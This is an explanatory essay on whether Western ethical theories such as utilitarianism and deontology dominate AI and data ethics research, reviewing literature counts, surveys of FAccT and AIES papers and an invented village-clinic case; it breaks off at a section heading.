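# Do Western ethical theories dominate AI and data ethics? The evidence, the critics and the alternatives

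## The claim, and the theories and conferences it refers to

AI ethics and data ethics are overlapping fields that study how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, and to collect, store and use data. Many scholars in both fields say that Western philosophy dominates them. For example, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) write in *African Data Ethics* that a significant portion of the work at two of the fields' main conferences, FAccT and AIES, is "primarily rooted in Western philosophy", and that Western traditions have dominated data ethics through frameworks such as utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Deontology is the family of theories that require some acts and forbid others, whatever the outcomes.

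Both statements come from the background part of a paper by Barrett and colleagues, who analysed 50 documents to draw up six principles for data ethics in Africa. They did not count the theories in conference papers. They cite two works for the statement about utilitarianism and deontology, but no source for the statement about FAccT and AIES. They treat the claim as a premise, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

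### The two conferences and the two fields

FAccT is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Its organisers describe it as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus. It covers systems that sort and score people and that inform decisions about matters such as credit, parole and immigration. The conference grew out of a series of workshops on machine learning. According to its published history, it first met in New York in February 2018, under the name FAT*, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. It joined ACM in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. The programme chairs accepted 325 of 985 papers for the Montréal meeting (FAccT, 2026).

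AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, also began in February 2018, in New Orleans. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference's founding statement called for experts in ethics, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history and politics to work on problems such as bias in data and the loss of jobs. The ninth conference met in Malmö in October 2026. In its proceedings, AAAI (2026) encourages people with differing backgrounds and beliefs to take part. This is evidence of the organisers' aims, but not of what the authors wrote.

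Moral philosophy is a fairly small part of FAccT. The conference asks authors to choose a primary focus area for each paper, and one of the six options is "normative foundations and implications". The call for papers defines this area as work that draws on moral and political philosophy, the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of science and related fields. Only 30 of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, about 9%, were in this area, compared with 115 in evaluation and 78 in the study of people's experiences with computer systems. Authors in the other areas may still rely on a moral theory, but most of them did not set out to write moral philosophy. It is unclear what it would mean for an audit of a hiring algorithm, for example, to be "rooted" in Kant's ethics.

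*What is data ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016) gives an influential definition of the field, dividing it into the ethics of data, of algorithms and of the practices around them. The ethics of algorithms includes artificial intelligence, machine learning and robots, so on this definition much of AI ethics falls inside data ethics. The overlap is not complete. Data ethics includes the question of who may read a census return, even if no computer is involved, while the question of whether an army should own autonomous weapons belongs to AI ethics and has little to do with data.

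In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) distinguishes between AI ethics research that judges the tasks and goals of AI systems against commitments people already hold and research that tries to build such commitments into the systems. Ratti mentions FAccT as a place for technical fixes of the latter sort. That now describes only part of the conference, since 32 of its 325 papers in 2026 had system development and deployment as their primary area.

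### The ethical theories

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts only by their outcomes. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, they held that an act is right if and only if the total good it brings to everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act available to the agent. A benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading, because a large loss to a few people can outweigh a small gain to many.

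Classic utilitarianism gives past events no weight of their own. If a doctor breaks a promise to a patient, a classic utilitarian objects to the harm that results, not to the broken promise itself. Some later consequentialists count knowledge, friendship or respect for rights as good in themselves, alongside happiness.

Deontologists deny that outcomes alone determine whether an act is right. The most influential deontologist, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), argued that all moral duties rest on a single principle of reason, the categorical imperative, which binds people whatever they want. He stated it in several ways, two of which can be used to test whether an act is permissible.

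The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* entry follows a reconstruction of the universal-law test that has four steps. A person first states her plan, including its circumstances and purpose. She then imagines a world in which everyone acts on that plan as if by a law of nature, and checks whether the plan is conceivable there. If it is, she asks whether she could rationally will to act on it in that world. Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay money but doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the practice the borrower means to exploit would not exist. The plan is therefore inconceivable as a universal law, and the duty not to act on it allows no exceptions for convenience. A world in which nobody ever helps anyone is conceivable, but Kant thought that nobody could rationally will it, and from this he derived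 a looser duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

The humanity test forbids people to treat humanity, in themselves or in others, merely as a means, but it allows them to make use of one another. A passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of transport does the driver no wrong if the driver could agree to this, for instance because the passenger pays the agreed fare. Kant used "humanity" to mean above all the capacity to reason and to choose one's own ends, so consent matters a great deal to modern Kantians.

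Contract theories derive principles from an agreement that people would make under fair conditions. Kant came close to this idea in another of his formulas, which requires people to act only on principles that a community of rational agents could accept, each with an equal share in making its laws. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs. He argued that they would put equal basic liberties first. They would then allow economic inequalities only if there was fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefited the worst-off most. Rawls offered this as an alternative to utilitarianism and acknowledged his debt to Kant. A reviewer who counts papers on Rawls as deontological will therefore find more deontology than one who puts contract theories in a separate category.

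Virtue ethics starts from good character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes it as one of three major approaches, alongside consequentialism and deontology, and illustrates the difference with a person in need. A utilitarian would say that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that it follows a rule such as treating others as one would wish to be treated, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent. All three would recommend helping, so an observer cannot tell from the recommendation alone which theory it is based on.

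### "Western" and "Global Majority"

In this debate "Western" usually refers to the traditions that began in ancient Greece and developed in Europe and later in North America. Bentham and Kant plainly belong to these traditions by birth and education, but it is less clear whether their ideas are Western in any stronger sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* entry begins with Mozi, who led a school of philosophy in China more than two thousand years before Bentham. Mozi urged his followers to give everyone's interests equal concern, and condemned costly funerals because they brought no practical benefit. Some writers call him the first utilitarian, but others dispute this, and his aims did differ from Bentham's. Mozi wanted to promote order, wealth and a large population, while Bentham wanted to promote happiness.

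Kant raises another difficulty because he meant his principles to hold for human beings in all times and cultures. A Kantian can accept that the theory comes from eighteenth-century Prussia and still deny that it is valid only for Europeans. A critic who calls a theory Western may be describing where it came from, which is easy to check, or questioning whether it applies elsewhere, which is harder to check.

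The label can also make the West look more uniform than it is. In *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) warn against what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called the "trait list approach", which treats a whole society as having one fixed set of beliefs. They retell the case of a doctor in California who wanted to know which cultural beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The reason was that the father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work. The same caution applies to claims such as "Western ethics is individualist", because utilitarians and Kantians have argued with each other for two centuries and both have Western critics.

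"Global Majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Indigenous world, who make up most of humanity. Many writers prefer it to "minorities" or "developing countries" because it does not describe people by what they lack. But it groups together peoples with very different philosophies and very unequal power. China, for example, belongs to the Global Majority by geography, yet Barrett and colleagues list it with the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as an economically powerful country where much AI research takes place. They report that many African practitioners regard China as a neocolonial partner of authoritarian governments. It is also unclear how to classify Black feminism and critical race theory as American scholars have developed them. Barrett and colleagues discuss this work among the alternatives to the dominant approach, but it would count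 as Western if theories were classified by country.

### Four meanings of "dominate"

People who say that Western theories dominate may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

The claim may mean that most papers name Western ethical theories. A researcher can test this by sampling papers and counting the theories that each one names. Papers that name no theory have to stay in the count. Suppose that 20 papers out of 100 name a theory, and that 15 of the 20 name utilitarianism. Utilitarianism then appears in 75% of the papers that name a theory but in only 15% of all papers, which is the figure that describes the field as a whole.

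The claim can also mean that most authors, or most of the people whom researchers study, are Western. The evidence for this is authors' affiliations and the countries where participants live, which surveys like Abeba Birhane and colleagues' study of FAccT and AIES papers can help to provide. Some well-known statements about the field are of this kind. *Global AI Ethics*, which reviews more than 800 works of social science, reports a bias toward perspectives held in the United States and a lack of research outside the United States and Western Europe. *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* likewise finds that European and North American perspectives dominate English-language writing on data ethics. Neither statement is about ethical theories such as utilitarianism or deontology, and where authors work doesn't determine which theories they use. For example, a philosopher in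 Nairobi may be a Kantian, and Barrett and colleagues wrote about African ethics from institutions in the United States.

Authors may also assume Western ideas without naming them. For example, they may take for granted that privacy belongs to individuals, or that each person decides alone whether to share data. Such assumptions may be common, and counting the names of philosophers will not reveal them. Ratti observes that a significant portion of AI ethics works from lists of principles, often explicitly modelled on biomedical ethics. The usual source is the list by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who present their principles as part of a "common morality" that applies to everyone. An author can apply such a list without mentioning any theory. To test for hidden assumptions, researchers have to read papers closely. They should decide beforehand what would count as a Western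 assumption, and compare the papers with texts from other traditions, because an idea that looks Western may also be common elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that Western ideas shape tools and rules, such as fairness formulas, the datasets developers use to test models, and official guidelines. To test this, researchers would examine the content of a tool or rule and the record of how its makers arrived at it. Resemblance to an ethical theory is weak evidence by itself. A measure that adds up errors across all users looks like a utilitarian sum, but an engineer may have picked it because it is easy to compute. The evidence would be stronger if the designers cited a theory, or if a different theory would have led to a different tool or rule.

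Barrett and colleagues' wording fits more than one of these meanings. "Rooted in" suggests assumptions that may be unstated, while the reference to utilitarianism and deontology suggests theories that authors name. Papers that mention neither theory could still have the roots that Barrett and colleagues describe.

### An invented case: the village clinic

The following case is invented. A village clinic could share the records of its 2,000 patients with a company. The clinic expects to catch 30 serious illnesses early as a result, and estimates a 5% risk that the records will leak. When asked, 1,960 patients consent and 40 refuse. The village council objects on everyone's behalf.

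A utilitarian would start by measuring the gains and losses on one scale. Let one unit be the harm that a leak does to one patient, and suppose that catching a serious illness early is worth 10 units. If the clinic shares all the records, the expected gain is 30 × 10 = 300 units. A leak would do 2,000 units of harm, so at a 5% risk the expected loss is 100 units. Sharing therefore has an expected net gain of 200 units. This result depends heavily on the value of an early diagnosis, and would be negative if that value were less than about 3.3 units.

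The utilitarian also has to consider leaving out the 40 people who refused. If they are as likely to be ill as everyone else, the clinic would then catch 29.4 illnesses on average, a gain of 294 units, against an expected loss of 98. The balance is 196, so using the 40 records is worth 4 more units, before counting any harm from overriding a refusal. For the utilitarian, a refusal matters only through its effects, so the clinic should leave the 40 out if each of them would lose more than a tenth of a unit through distress at being ignored.

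Likewise, the council's objection counts in the sum only through its effect on people's well-being. If villagers lost trust in the clinic and stayed away, and 20 serious illnesses went unnoticed as a result, the loss of 200 units would exceed the gain from sharing the 1,960 records.

A Kantian would begin with the 40. Using their records against their will to benefit other people treats them merely as a means, even if it might help the clinic catch illnesses. The universal-law test can support the same verdict. Suppose the clinic collected the records under a promise of confidentiality and now plans to break that promise whenever it expects to do good. If every clinic did this, patients would not believe the promise, and the plan relies on their having believed it. But the result depends on how one words the plan, which is a familiar difficulty with the test.

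A Kantian would permit sharing the other 1,960 records if the patients' consent is genuine. The patients must know about the risk of a leak and what the company intends to do, and be free to refuse without losing their treatment. The company's purposes also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Kant suggests that people may have a duty to refuse data to AI systems designed for surveillance or manipulation. If the purposes are acceptable, the clinic's general duty to help the sick is a reason to share the records.

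The Kantian can learn from the council, for example about pressure on patients to agree. The council might also speak for patients who had authorised it, but its authority would then come from them. Neither the utilitarian nor the Kantian has to give the council's objection any weight of its own. The council may hold that the records belong to the village together, so that 1,960 separate agreements do not amount to the village's agreement. A consequentialist who valued a community's self-government for its own sake could take account of this claim, as could a deontologist who believed in the rights of groups. But someone could apply Bentham's sum or Kant's two tests correctly without ever considering the claim.

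## Which ethical theories research papers use

Barrett and colleagues cite two works for their statement that Western traditions dominate data ethics through utilitarianism and deontology. In the philosophical essay *Towards an ethical framework about Big Data era*, Morán-Reyes (2022) argues that the main ethical challenges of big data for the information sciences do not concern whether professionals work impartially or keep up their technical training. The essay approaches these challenges through normative ethics (the study of which acts are right), metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) and hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation). In *Digital Ethics*, Heavin and O'Connor (2024) use normative ethics to judge five "wicked" problems (tangled ones that affect many parties) and propose principles and strategies for managers and IT staff. Their abstract mentions no survey of the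 literature.

Both works apply ethical theory to a practical subject and don't measure how often other authors use each theory. Karastergiou (2025), in *Data Ethics*, does the same, taking deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics as the basic, traditional theories and applying them to AI. This paper is one example of the practice that Barrett and colleagues describe, but someone would have to count many such papers to show that the practice is dominant.

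Other authors assert in passing that Western theories dominate. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms*, Veisi, Englert and colleagues (2025) write that deontology, consequentialism and hybrids of the two currently dominate AI ethics research. But they surveyed 111 people and interviewed 38 experts about ChatGPT, so their study has no bearing on that claim. They also divide human ethics into consequentialism and utilitarianism, although utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism.

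Several teams have done the counting, and their results are less uniform than these remarks suggest.

### A count in information systems research

The most direct attempt to measure which theories papers use comes from information systems, the academic field that studies how organisations use computer technology. Hafner, Hammerschmidt and Stolz (2024), in *Analyzing The Use of Ethical Theories Within AI Ethics Research*, searched four databases in September 2023 and got 1,234 hits. They removed 75 duplicates, 424 items in the wrong format (such as posters and unfinished papers) and 674 that did not fit their question, which left 61 papers. Coders assigned each paper to deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics, contractarianism or "other", and noted whether it named the theory, relied on it implicitly or had none. In a second round of training, the coders reached an agreement score of 0.82,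 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Hafner and colleagues conclude that deontology dominates. They classify as deontological both the 37.70% of papers (23) that involve "specific contracts" for designing or managing AI and the 20.97% (13) that follow specific ethical principles. If the two groups don't overlap, deontology has 36 papers, or 59%. Consequentialism and virtue ethics have 4.84% (three papers) each.

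The result depends almost entirely on how the papers are classified. If the 23 papers on contracts had their own category, it would be the largest, and deontology would fall to 13 papers, about 21%. Hafner and colleagues don't report enough to show how many deontology papers would remain if the lists of principles were also counted separately.

There are good reasons to question both classifications. The coding table has a separate code for contractarianism, and Hafner and colleagues don't explain why contracts appear under deontology in the results. Kant's influence on Rawls could justify this. But "contracts" may also mean ordinary agreements between the parties to an AI project, which a company could sign whatever ethical theory it followed.

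The lists of principles raise a similar problem. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of computer science papers, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) distinguish between principles that follow from an ethical theory and what they call "AI keystones", such as beneficence, privacy and transparency. They warn that people easily confuse the two. A utilitarian can endorse every item on a typical list of keystones because of its effects, and beneficence, the duty to do good, is close to the core of utilitarianism. Recommending such a list therefore does not commit a paper to either utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.

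Some of the coding of implicit theories is also hard to follow. Hafner and colleagues give an example of implicit deontology, a sentence in which two authors assume that human moral reasoning is a kind of computation. This is a claim about how minds work, and a utilitarian could accept it as easily as a Kantian.

The results differ again in the 16 papers from leading journals and conferences. Ten (62.5%) deal with applied ethics, two (12.5%) with consequentialism, and one each (6.25%) with deontology and virtue ethics, so consequentialism is ahead of deontology by only one paper. Hafner and colleagues add that applied ethics often rests on a deontological view, which they describe as implicit in 18.75% of cases and absent in another 18.75%. However, a paper with no theory is hard to count as evidence for deontology.

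The percentages also use different denominators, since 37.70% is 23 out of 61, while 20.97% is 13 out of 62 and 4.84% is three out of 62. The table's heading gives 62, but its categories add up to 61. Hafner and colleagues say that 32.73% of all 61 papers explicitly name a theory, but that percentage matches 18 out of 55. None of these slips is large enough to change the ranking.

The sample includes at least four papers from AIES and one from FAccT. That is too few to describe either conference, so even a sound result would apply mainly to information systems.

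### Counts in machine ethics

Machine ethics is a narrower field, whose researchers try to build systems that behave ethically. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field's early history and found 49 papers that described a system in enough detail for someone to build it. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory in each. The team then sent a draft to the papers' authors. Eighteen replied. Six agreed with the classification, and 12 proposed changes, mostly minor.

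The classification has 50 entries, because one paper describes both a utilitarian system called Jeremy and a duty-based one called W.D. Fifteen entries are purely deontological and nine purely consequentialist. Twelve are hybrids, four let the user choose a theory, and eight are too ambiguous to place. Two use particularism, the view that general principles cannot settle individual cases. No system is based on virtue ethics alone. If the hybrids are included, 35 of the 50 entries (70%) contain some deontology or consequentialism. This is the best evidence in any of the reviews that these two theories predominate, although it covers a small field and ends in 2020.

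Even careful coders have trouble telling utilitarian designs from Kantian ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a machine built by a rule utilitarian, who wants everyone to follow the rules that maximise well-being, can look very much like one built by a Kantian. Both machines follow a list of rules, perhaps even the same list. To tell them apart, a coder has to know why the designer chose the rules, and many designers don't explain this.

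Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, extended the count to the start of 2024 for reinforcement learning. In this technique, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a policy that earns the highest total reward. They give the number of relevant papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another, and their table of ethical theories has 43. Twelve of these are deontological, 11 consequentialist and four based on virtue ethics. The largest group, with 13 papers, uses "human expert values", meaning the system learns from people's evaluations or demonstrations. Five papers have no specified theory, and two are counted in two groups.

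Most of the papers did not state an ethical theory, so Vishwanath and colleagues had to infer one. If the researchers had encoded norms or rules, the paper counted as deontological, even if the system maximised a numerical score. If a paper did not mention rules or norms, it counted as consequentialist, so a paper could be classified that way even if its authors had no view about outcomes.

Four papers by a single team illustrate the difficulty of classifying research by ethical theory. All four use a game in which rubbish blocks a character's path, and the character has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at others. Vishwanath and colleagues classify two of the papers as consequentialist and two as deontological. Their methods may differ enough to justify this, but the desired behaviour is the same in all four papers, and a virtue ethicist would approve of it too.

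### Does utilitarianism or deontology prevail?

Researchers disagree about which theory is most common. Hafner and colleagues say it is deontology. White, Samuel and colleagues, in *Mapping the ethic-theoretical foundations of artificial intelligence research* (2024), examined 36 papers from business and technology databases and found that most focus on deontology or virtue ethics. Woodgate and Ajmeri report that authors discuss utilitarianism much more than some other principles. According to *ApplE* (2025), a paper on representing ethical concepts in software, most computer models of ethics refer to one or more of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. This is difficult to reconcile with Tolmeijer and colleagues' list, which includes no pure virtue system.

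The table gives the number of papers or systems for each theory where the reviews allow a count. For Woodgate and Ajmeri, this is the number of works their tables list under each theory. One work can appear under several theories.

| Review | Total | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues, all papers, with contracts and principles as deontology | 61 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
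| Hafner and colleagues, leading outlets | 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues, single-theory systems | 50 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | 43 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Woodgate and Ajmeri | 60 | 21 | 22 (utilitarianism only) | 18 |

Only the first row shows a large lead for either theory, and that lead depends on how one classifies contracts and principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri's remark about utilitarianism is correct, but they compare it with minor principles such as "do no harm", which has two works. Utilitarianism has only one more work than deontology and four more than virtue ethics. Their list also includes classics of philosophy, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism*, so it isn't purely a sample of research on AI.

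Much of the disagreement arises because the reviewers looked at different material. Hafner and colleagues read many papers about guidelines and management, which are full of duties and requirements. A reviewer of reinforcement learning sees systems that maximise a number, which looks like consequentialism. Deontology may be more common in writing about AI policy and consequentialism in the design of learning systems, but no team has compared the two areas using a single coding scheme.

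### Papers that name no theory

In several of these samples, most papers don't name an ethical theory. The clearest figures come from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in this field, such as those on systems that detect moral values in text. Of these, 66 (72%) don't mention consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics. Of the 26 that mention at least one of these theories, only 16 go into any detail.

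Most papers in this sample, 59 in all, instead use ideas from moral psychology, which studies how people actually make moral judgements. Of these, 49 rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which explains people's moral reasoning, and the variation in it, by a set of innate foundations but provides no standard for which acts are right. Seventeen papers mention neither moral philosophy nor moral psychology.

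The lack of an ethical theory is not always a fault, because a researcher can study which values people express on social media without one. Vida and colleagues object when researchers collect people's opinions and then train a system to judge new situations. They discuss Delphi, a model whose developers set out to describe the moral judgements people make, but which critics attacked for making moral judgements itself.

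Hafner and colleagues likewise report that only about a third of the 61 papers in their sample explicitly name an ethical theory, even though they had already removed 99 papers that they could not relate to one. If those 99 were included, the 36 papers that they count as deontological would make up 22.5% of 160 papers instead of 59% of 61. This correction is rough, because they also removed papers for other reasons. White and colleagues also conclude that surprisingly little of the AI ethics literature explicitly refers to its theoretical foundations.

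These figures count against the claim that most papers name utilitarianism or deontology, at least in the fields the reviews cover, but the papers could still have unstated Western assumptions.

### Are rules and totals easier to program?

Vishwanath and colleagues find the dominance of deontology and consequentialism unsurprising because the two are arguably easier to turn into code. Tolmeijer and colleagues give a similar explanation for the near absence of virtue ethics and particularism. A programmer can write a deontological rule as a condition that blocks certain actions, and the total value of an action's consequences as a number for the system to maximise. It is much less clear how to code a virtue such as generosity. An observer cannot tell from a single action whether an agent is generous, since that depends on the agent's reasons, and it is doubtful whether a machine has a character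 at all. A particularist system would have to recognise which features matter in cases that nobody foresaw.

But Tolmeijer and colleagues describe several difficulties in programming a machine to follow ethical rules or weigh consequences. If a machine follows its rules strictly, the programmer has to write every exception into the rule, which can make it extremely long. Rules also conflict, and someone has to decide which comes first. For a consequentialist system, the programmer has to decide which consequences to include, how far into the future to follow them and how to measure well-being. Counting deaths may be enough in a simple puzzle, but in a hospital the answer can change with the measure. Calculating the consequences may also take too long to be useful.

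If convenience affects which theory researchers choose, the mix of theories should change with the technology. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed used older techniques such as logical reasoning, and only about 10% relied purely on learning. Among the systems that used a single theory, deontology led consequentialism by 15 to nine. In Vishwanath and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning, where systems maximise a reward, it led by only 12 to 11. The difference fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak because the numbers are small and Vishwanath and colleagues counted papers without explicit rules as consequentialist by default.

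The explanation also does not fit Morán-Reyes and Karastergiou, who were not writing code, though it may apply to people who build systems. Familiarity is a more plausible reason for authors like them. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest that researchers use utilitarianism because it has a long history and is well known.

More importantly, ease of programming cannot explain why the rules and totals should be Western. The Indian principle of ahimsa, which White and colleagues describe as doing no harm, could serve as a rule in a program about as easily as a Kantian prohibition. Mozi's goals of order, wealth and a large population are no harder to add up than Bentham's happiness, and population is easier to count. At most, ease of programming explains why builders prefer rules and totals to virtues. Their choice of European ones needs another explanation, such as what universities teach or which works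 researchers cite. Veisi and colleagues mention further barriers to using Confucian and Indigenous ethics, including a shortage of suitable datasets and of agreed ways to evaluate the results. These barriers are partly effects of earlier neglect, since researchers create datasets for the theories they already use.

### What the reviewers could have found

A review's findings are limited by its search terms and categories. Hafner and colleagues searched for "virtue ethics", "utilitarianism", "consequentialism" and "deontology", along with general terms such as "ethics" and "moral philosophy". A paper on Ubuntu, the southern African ethic that a person becomes a person through other people, could have entered their sample through the general terms. But the coders would have had to label it "other" or fit it into a Western category. Woodgate and Ajmeri searched for consequentialism, deontology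 and utilitarianism by name, as well as for words like "equality" and "bias". Vida and colleagues acknowledge that their three families of theories are those of Western philosophy.

A scheme like this has no separate count of non-Western theories, so it can compare deontology with utilitarianism but cannot show that Western theories outnumber all others. Tolmeijer and colleagues and Vishwanath and colleagues did somewhat better. They searched for general terms such as "machine ethics" rather than for named theories, so their searches did not favour Western ones. But they still sorted the results into the familiar categories, plus a few others such as "ambiguous" and "human expert values". A robot designed on Confucian principles could have been counted under virtue ethics, and a reader of the totals would take it for Western.

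White and colleagues came closest to testing this problem. They began by searching for seven words, all from Western theory: "utilitarian", "teleological", "consequentialist", "deontic", "deontological", "virtue" and "virtuous". The search produced 380 hits, 215 of them for "virtue" or "virtuous". The raw hits are a poor measure of the popularity of virtue ethics, since "by virtue of" is a common English phrase. After removing duplicates and papers that used the words only in passing, White and colleagues had 36 papers.

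Some work in this sample did draw on other traditions, including a paper on Confucian virtue ethics and one on social robots and Ubuntu. White and colleagues then searched the AI literature for "non-Western ethic", using a tool that maps citations between papers, and found 13 publications that the original search had missed. These included work on Buddhist, African and Navajo approaches.

The counts of 36 Western and 13 non-Western works do not give a reliable ratio, because the two searches used different tools and different kinds of search terms. The second search probably also missed many works, since an author who writes about Ubuntu has little reason to call it "non-Western". The tool's results were also unstable, rising from 12 to 17 when White and colleagues repeated a search for "utilitarian ethic" while preparing their paper. Their finding still shows that adding even one non-Western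 search term can uncover a body of work that Western terms miss. A fairer count would require searching for Ubuntu, Confucianism and other traditions by name, as White and colleagues did for utilitarianism, and recording the papers that use no theory.

Zoshak and Dew reviewed research on artificial moral agents, which are machines designed to make moral decisions, and concluded that Western ethical values dominated at the expense of other theories, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025). This supports the critics, but only for one specialised field. McKinlay and colleagues add that Zoshak and Dew coded the papers using categories chosen in advance, so the strength of the result depends on how fully those categories covered other traditions.

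Three reviews also leave out work on AI ethics in Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and other languages besides English, whatever theories it uses. Hafner and colleagues removed 21 items because they were not in English, McKinlay and colleagues left out 13 papers for the same reason, and White and colleagues searched only for papers in English.

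## What surveys of FAccT and AIES show about papers, authors and research subjects

Hafner and colleagues' sample contained too few papers from FAccT and AIES to describe either conference. Other teams have surveyed the two conferences directly. They recorded what the papers are about, whose data the authors used and where the authors work, but they did not count ethical theories.

### Concrete and abstract papers

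*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 of the 535 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021. Annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. They first labelled the paper concrete or abstract. A concrete paper discusses ethics in relation to an existing technology, a particular group of people or a specific cultural setting. An abstract paper lacks such context, for example because it relies on thought experiments, universal principles or a purely mathematical definition of fairness.

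The annotators then judged how seriously the paper took the unequal effects of algorithms on different groups. The label was "strong" if these effects were the paper's main subject, "medium" if it discussed them substantially, "weak" if it mentioned them in passing and "agnostic" if it did not mention them at all. They labelled a paper "inadequate" if they considered its treatment of the subject naive or harmful. For strong, medium and weak papers, they also recorded whether the authors named the affected groups.

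Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers. Their agreement scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.92 on the three measures, on the same scale as Hafner and colleagues' 0.82. The annotators clearly understood the scheme the same way, although some labels depend on political judgements that other readers might not share. One paper they rated inadequate describes a system, developed with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, that predicts who will be arrested again so that the city can offer those people social services. Birhane and colleagues objected that the paper hardly considered racism in the justice system.

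Overall, 272 papers (52%) were concrete, and the share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. Some 40% of papers were silent on unequal effects, but this share fell from 61% to 29% over the same period, while strong and medium papers together rose from 12% to 37%. The two conferences developed differently:

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES, concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% | 48% |
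| FAccT, concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% | 58% |
| AIES, silent on unequal effects | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| FAccT, silent on unequal effects | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% | 25% |

The fall in the share of papers with no mention of unequal effects came mostly from AIES. At FAccT that share was higher in 2021 than in 2018, though there were only 16 papers in 2018, two of them with no mention. Authors named the affected groups in 89% of papers mainly about unequal effects and in 38% of papers that mentioned the effects in passing. They named groups defined by race and gender far more often than any others.

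Birhane and colleagues did not code papers by ethical tradition. In their abstract, they list "Western canonical philosophy" as one of three broad categories of work in the field, alongside mathematical methods and critical studies of data and algorithms. But these categories come from the conceptual part of the paper, where they argue against abstract ethics, and they don't count the papers in each. Anyone who cites the study to show that Western philosophy dominates FAccT and AIES is relying on that argument rather than on the 526 annotated papers.

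The "abstract" label doesn't show whether a paper is Western either. A utilitarian analysis of a particular welfare algorithm's costs and benefits would be concrete, while an essay on what Ubuntu implies for fairness in general could count as abstract. Many abstract papers are mathematical and may not use any moral theory.

Some papers did not suit the scheme. Birhane and colleagues found one paper, on China's Social Credit System, compelling but hard to fit into the "fairness" template that most papers at the two conferences seemed to follow. The paper discussed what counts as good and bad conduct and how moral behaviour relates to material reward. A scheme designed for typical papers may therefore describe unusual ones badly, and the unusual ones matter most to someone looking for other traditions.

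### Topics since 2018

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cover a longer period, starting with the first FAccT and AIES meetings in 2018. They compare research on AI ethics with research on AI safety, which deals with topics such as keeping advanced systems under control. Their AI ethics sample has 1,775 papers, 942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a detailed list of risks and remedies.

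The most common risk was bias in automated decisions, with 843 papers. Another 319 dealt with the lack of suitable ways to measure fairness. Only 95 concerned the neglect of metaethics and moral pluralism, and 26 concerned moral differences between cultures. Among the remedies, 453 papers studied the sources of bias and 370 studied fairness metrics, but only 55 fell under "metaethical studies and cross-cultural ethics".

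At most 1.5% of the 1,775 conference papers were about moral differences between cultures, and at most 3.1% proposed metaethical or cross-cultural work as a remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also applied the labels to 1,780 papers on AI safety, and it is unclear whether the counts include them. If they do, the conference figures are lower.

Comparing moral traditions is therefore a minor topic at FAccT and AIES. But a paper's topic doesn't show which moral theory it uses. A paper could judge a hiring algorithm by Confucian standards without discussing cultural differences, and it would be labelled "bias in automated decisions", as would a paper based on Rawls or on no theory. The conferences have published work from more than one tradition. The title of *Welfarist Moral Grounding for Transparent AI* (FAccT, 2023) refers to the view, shared by utilitarians, that well-being is what ultimately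 matters. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (AIES, 2024) uses a Hindu concept of duties that depend on a person's situation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study researchers' philosophical worldviews because they thought this would require sociologists and anthropologists. They add that little such research on the AI ethics community exists.

### Whose data the papers use

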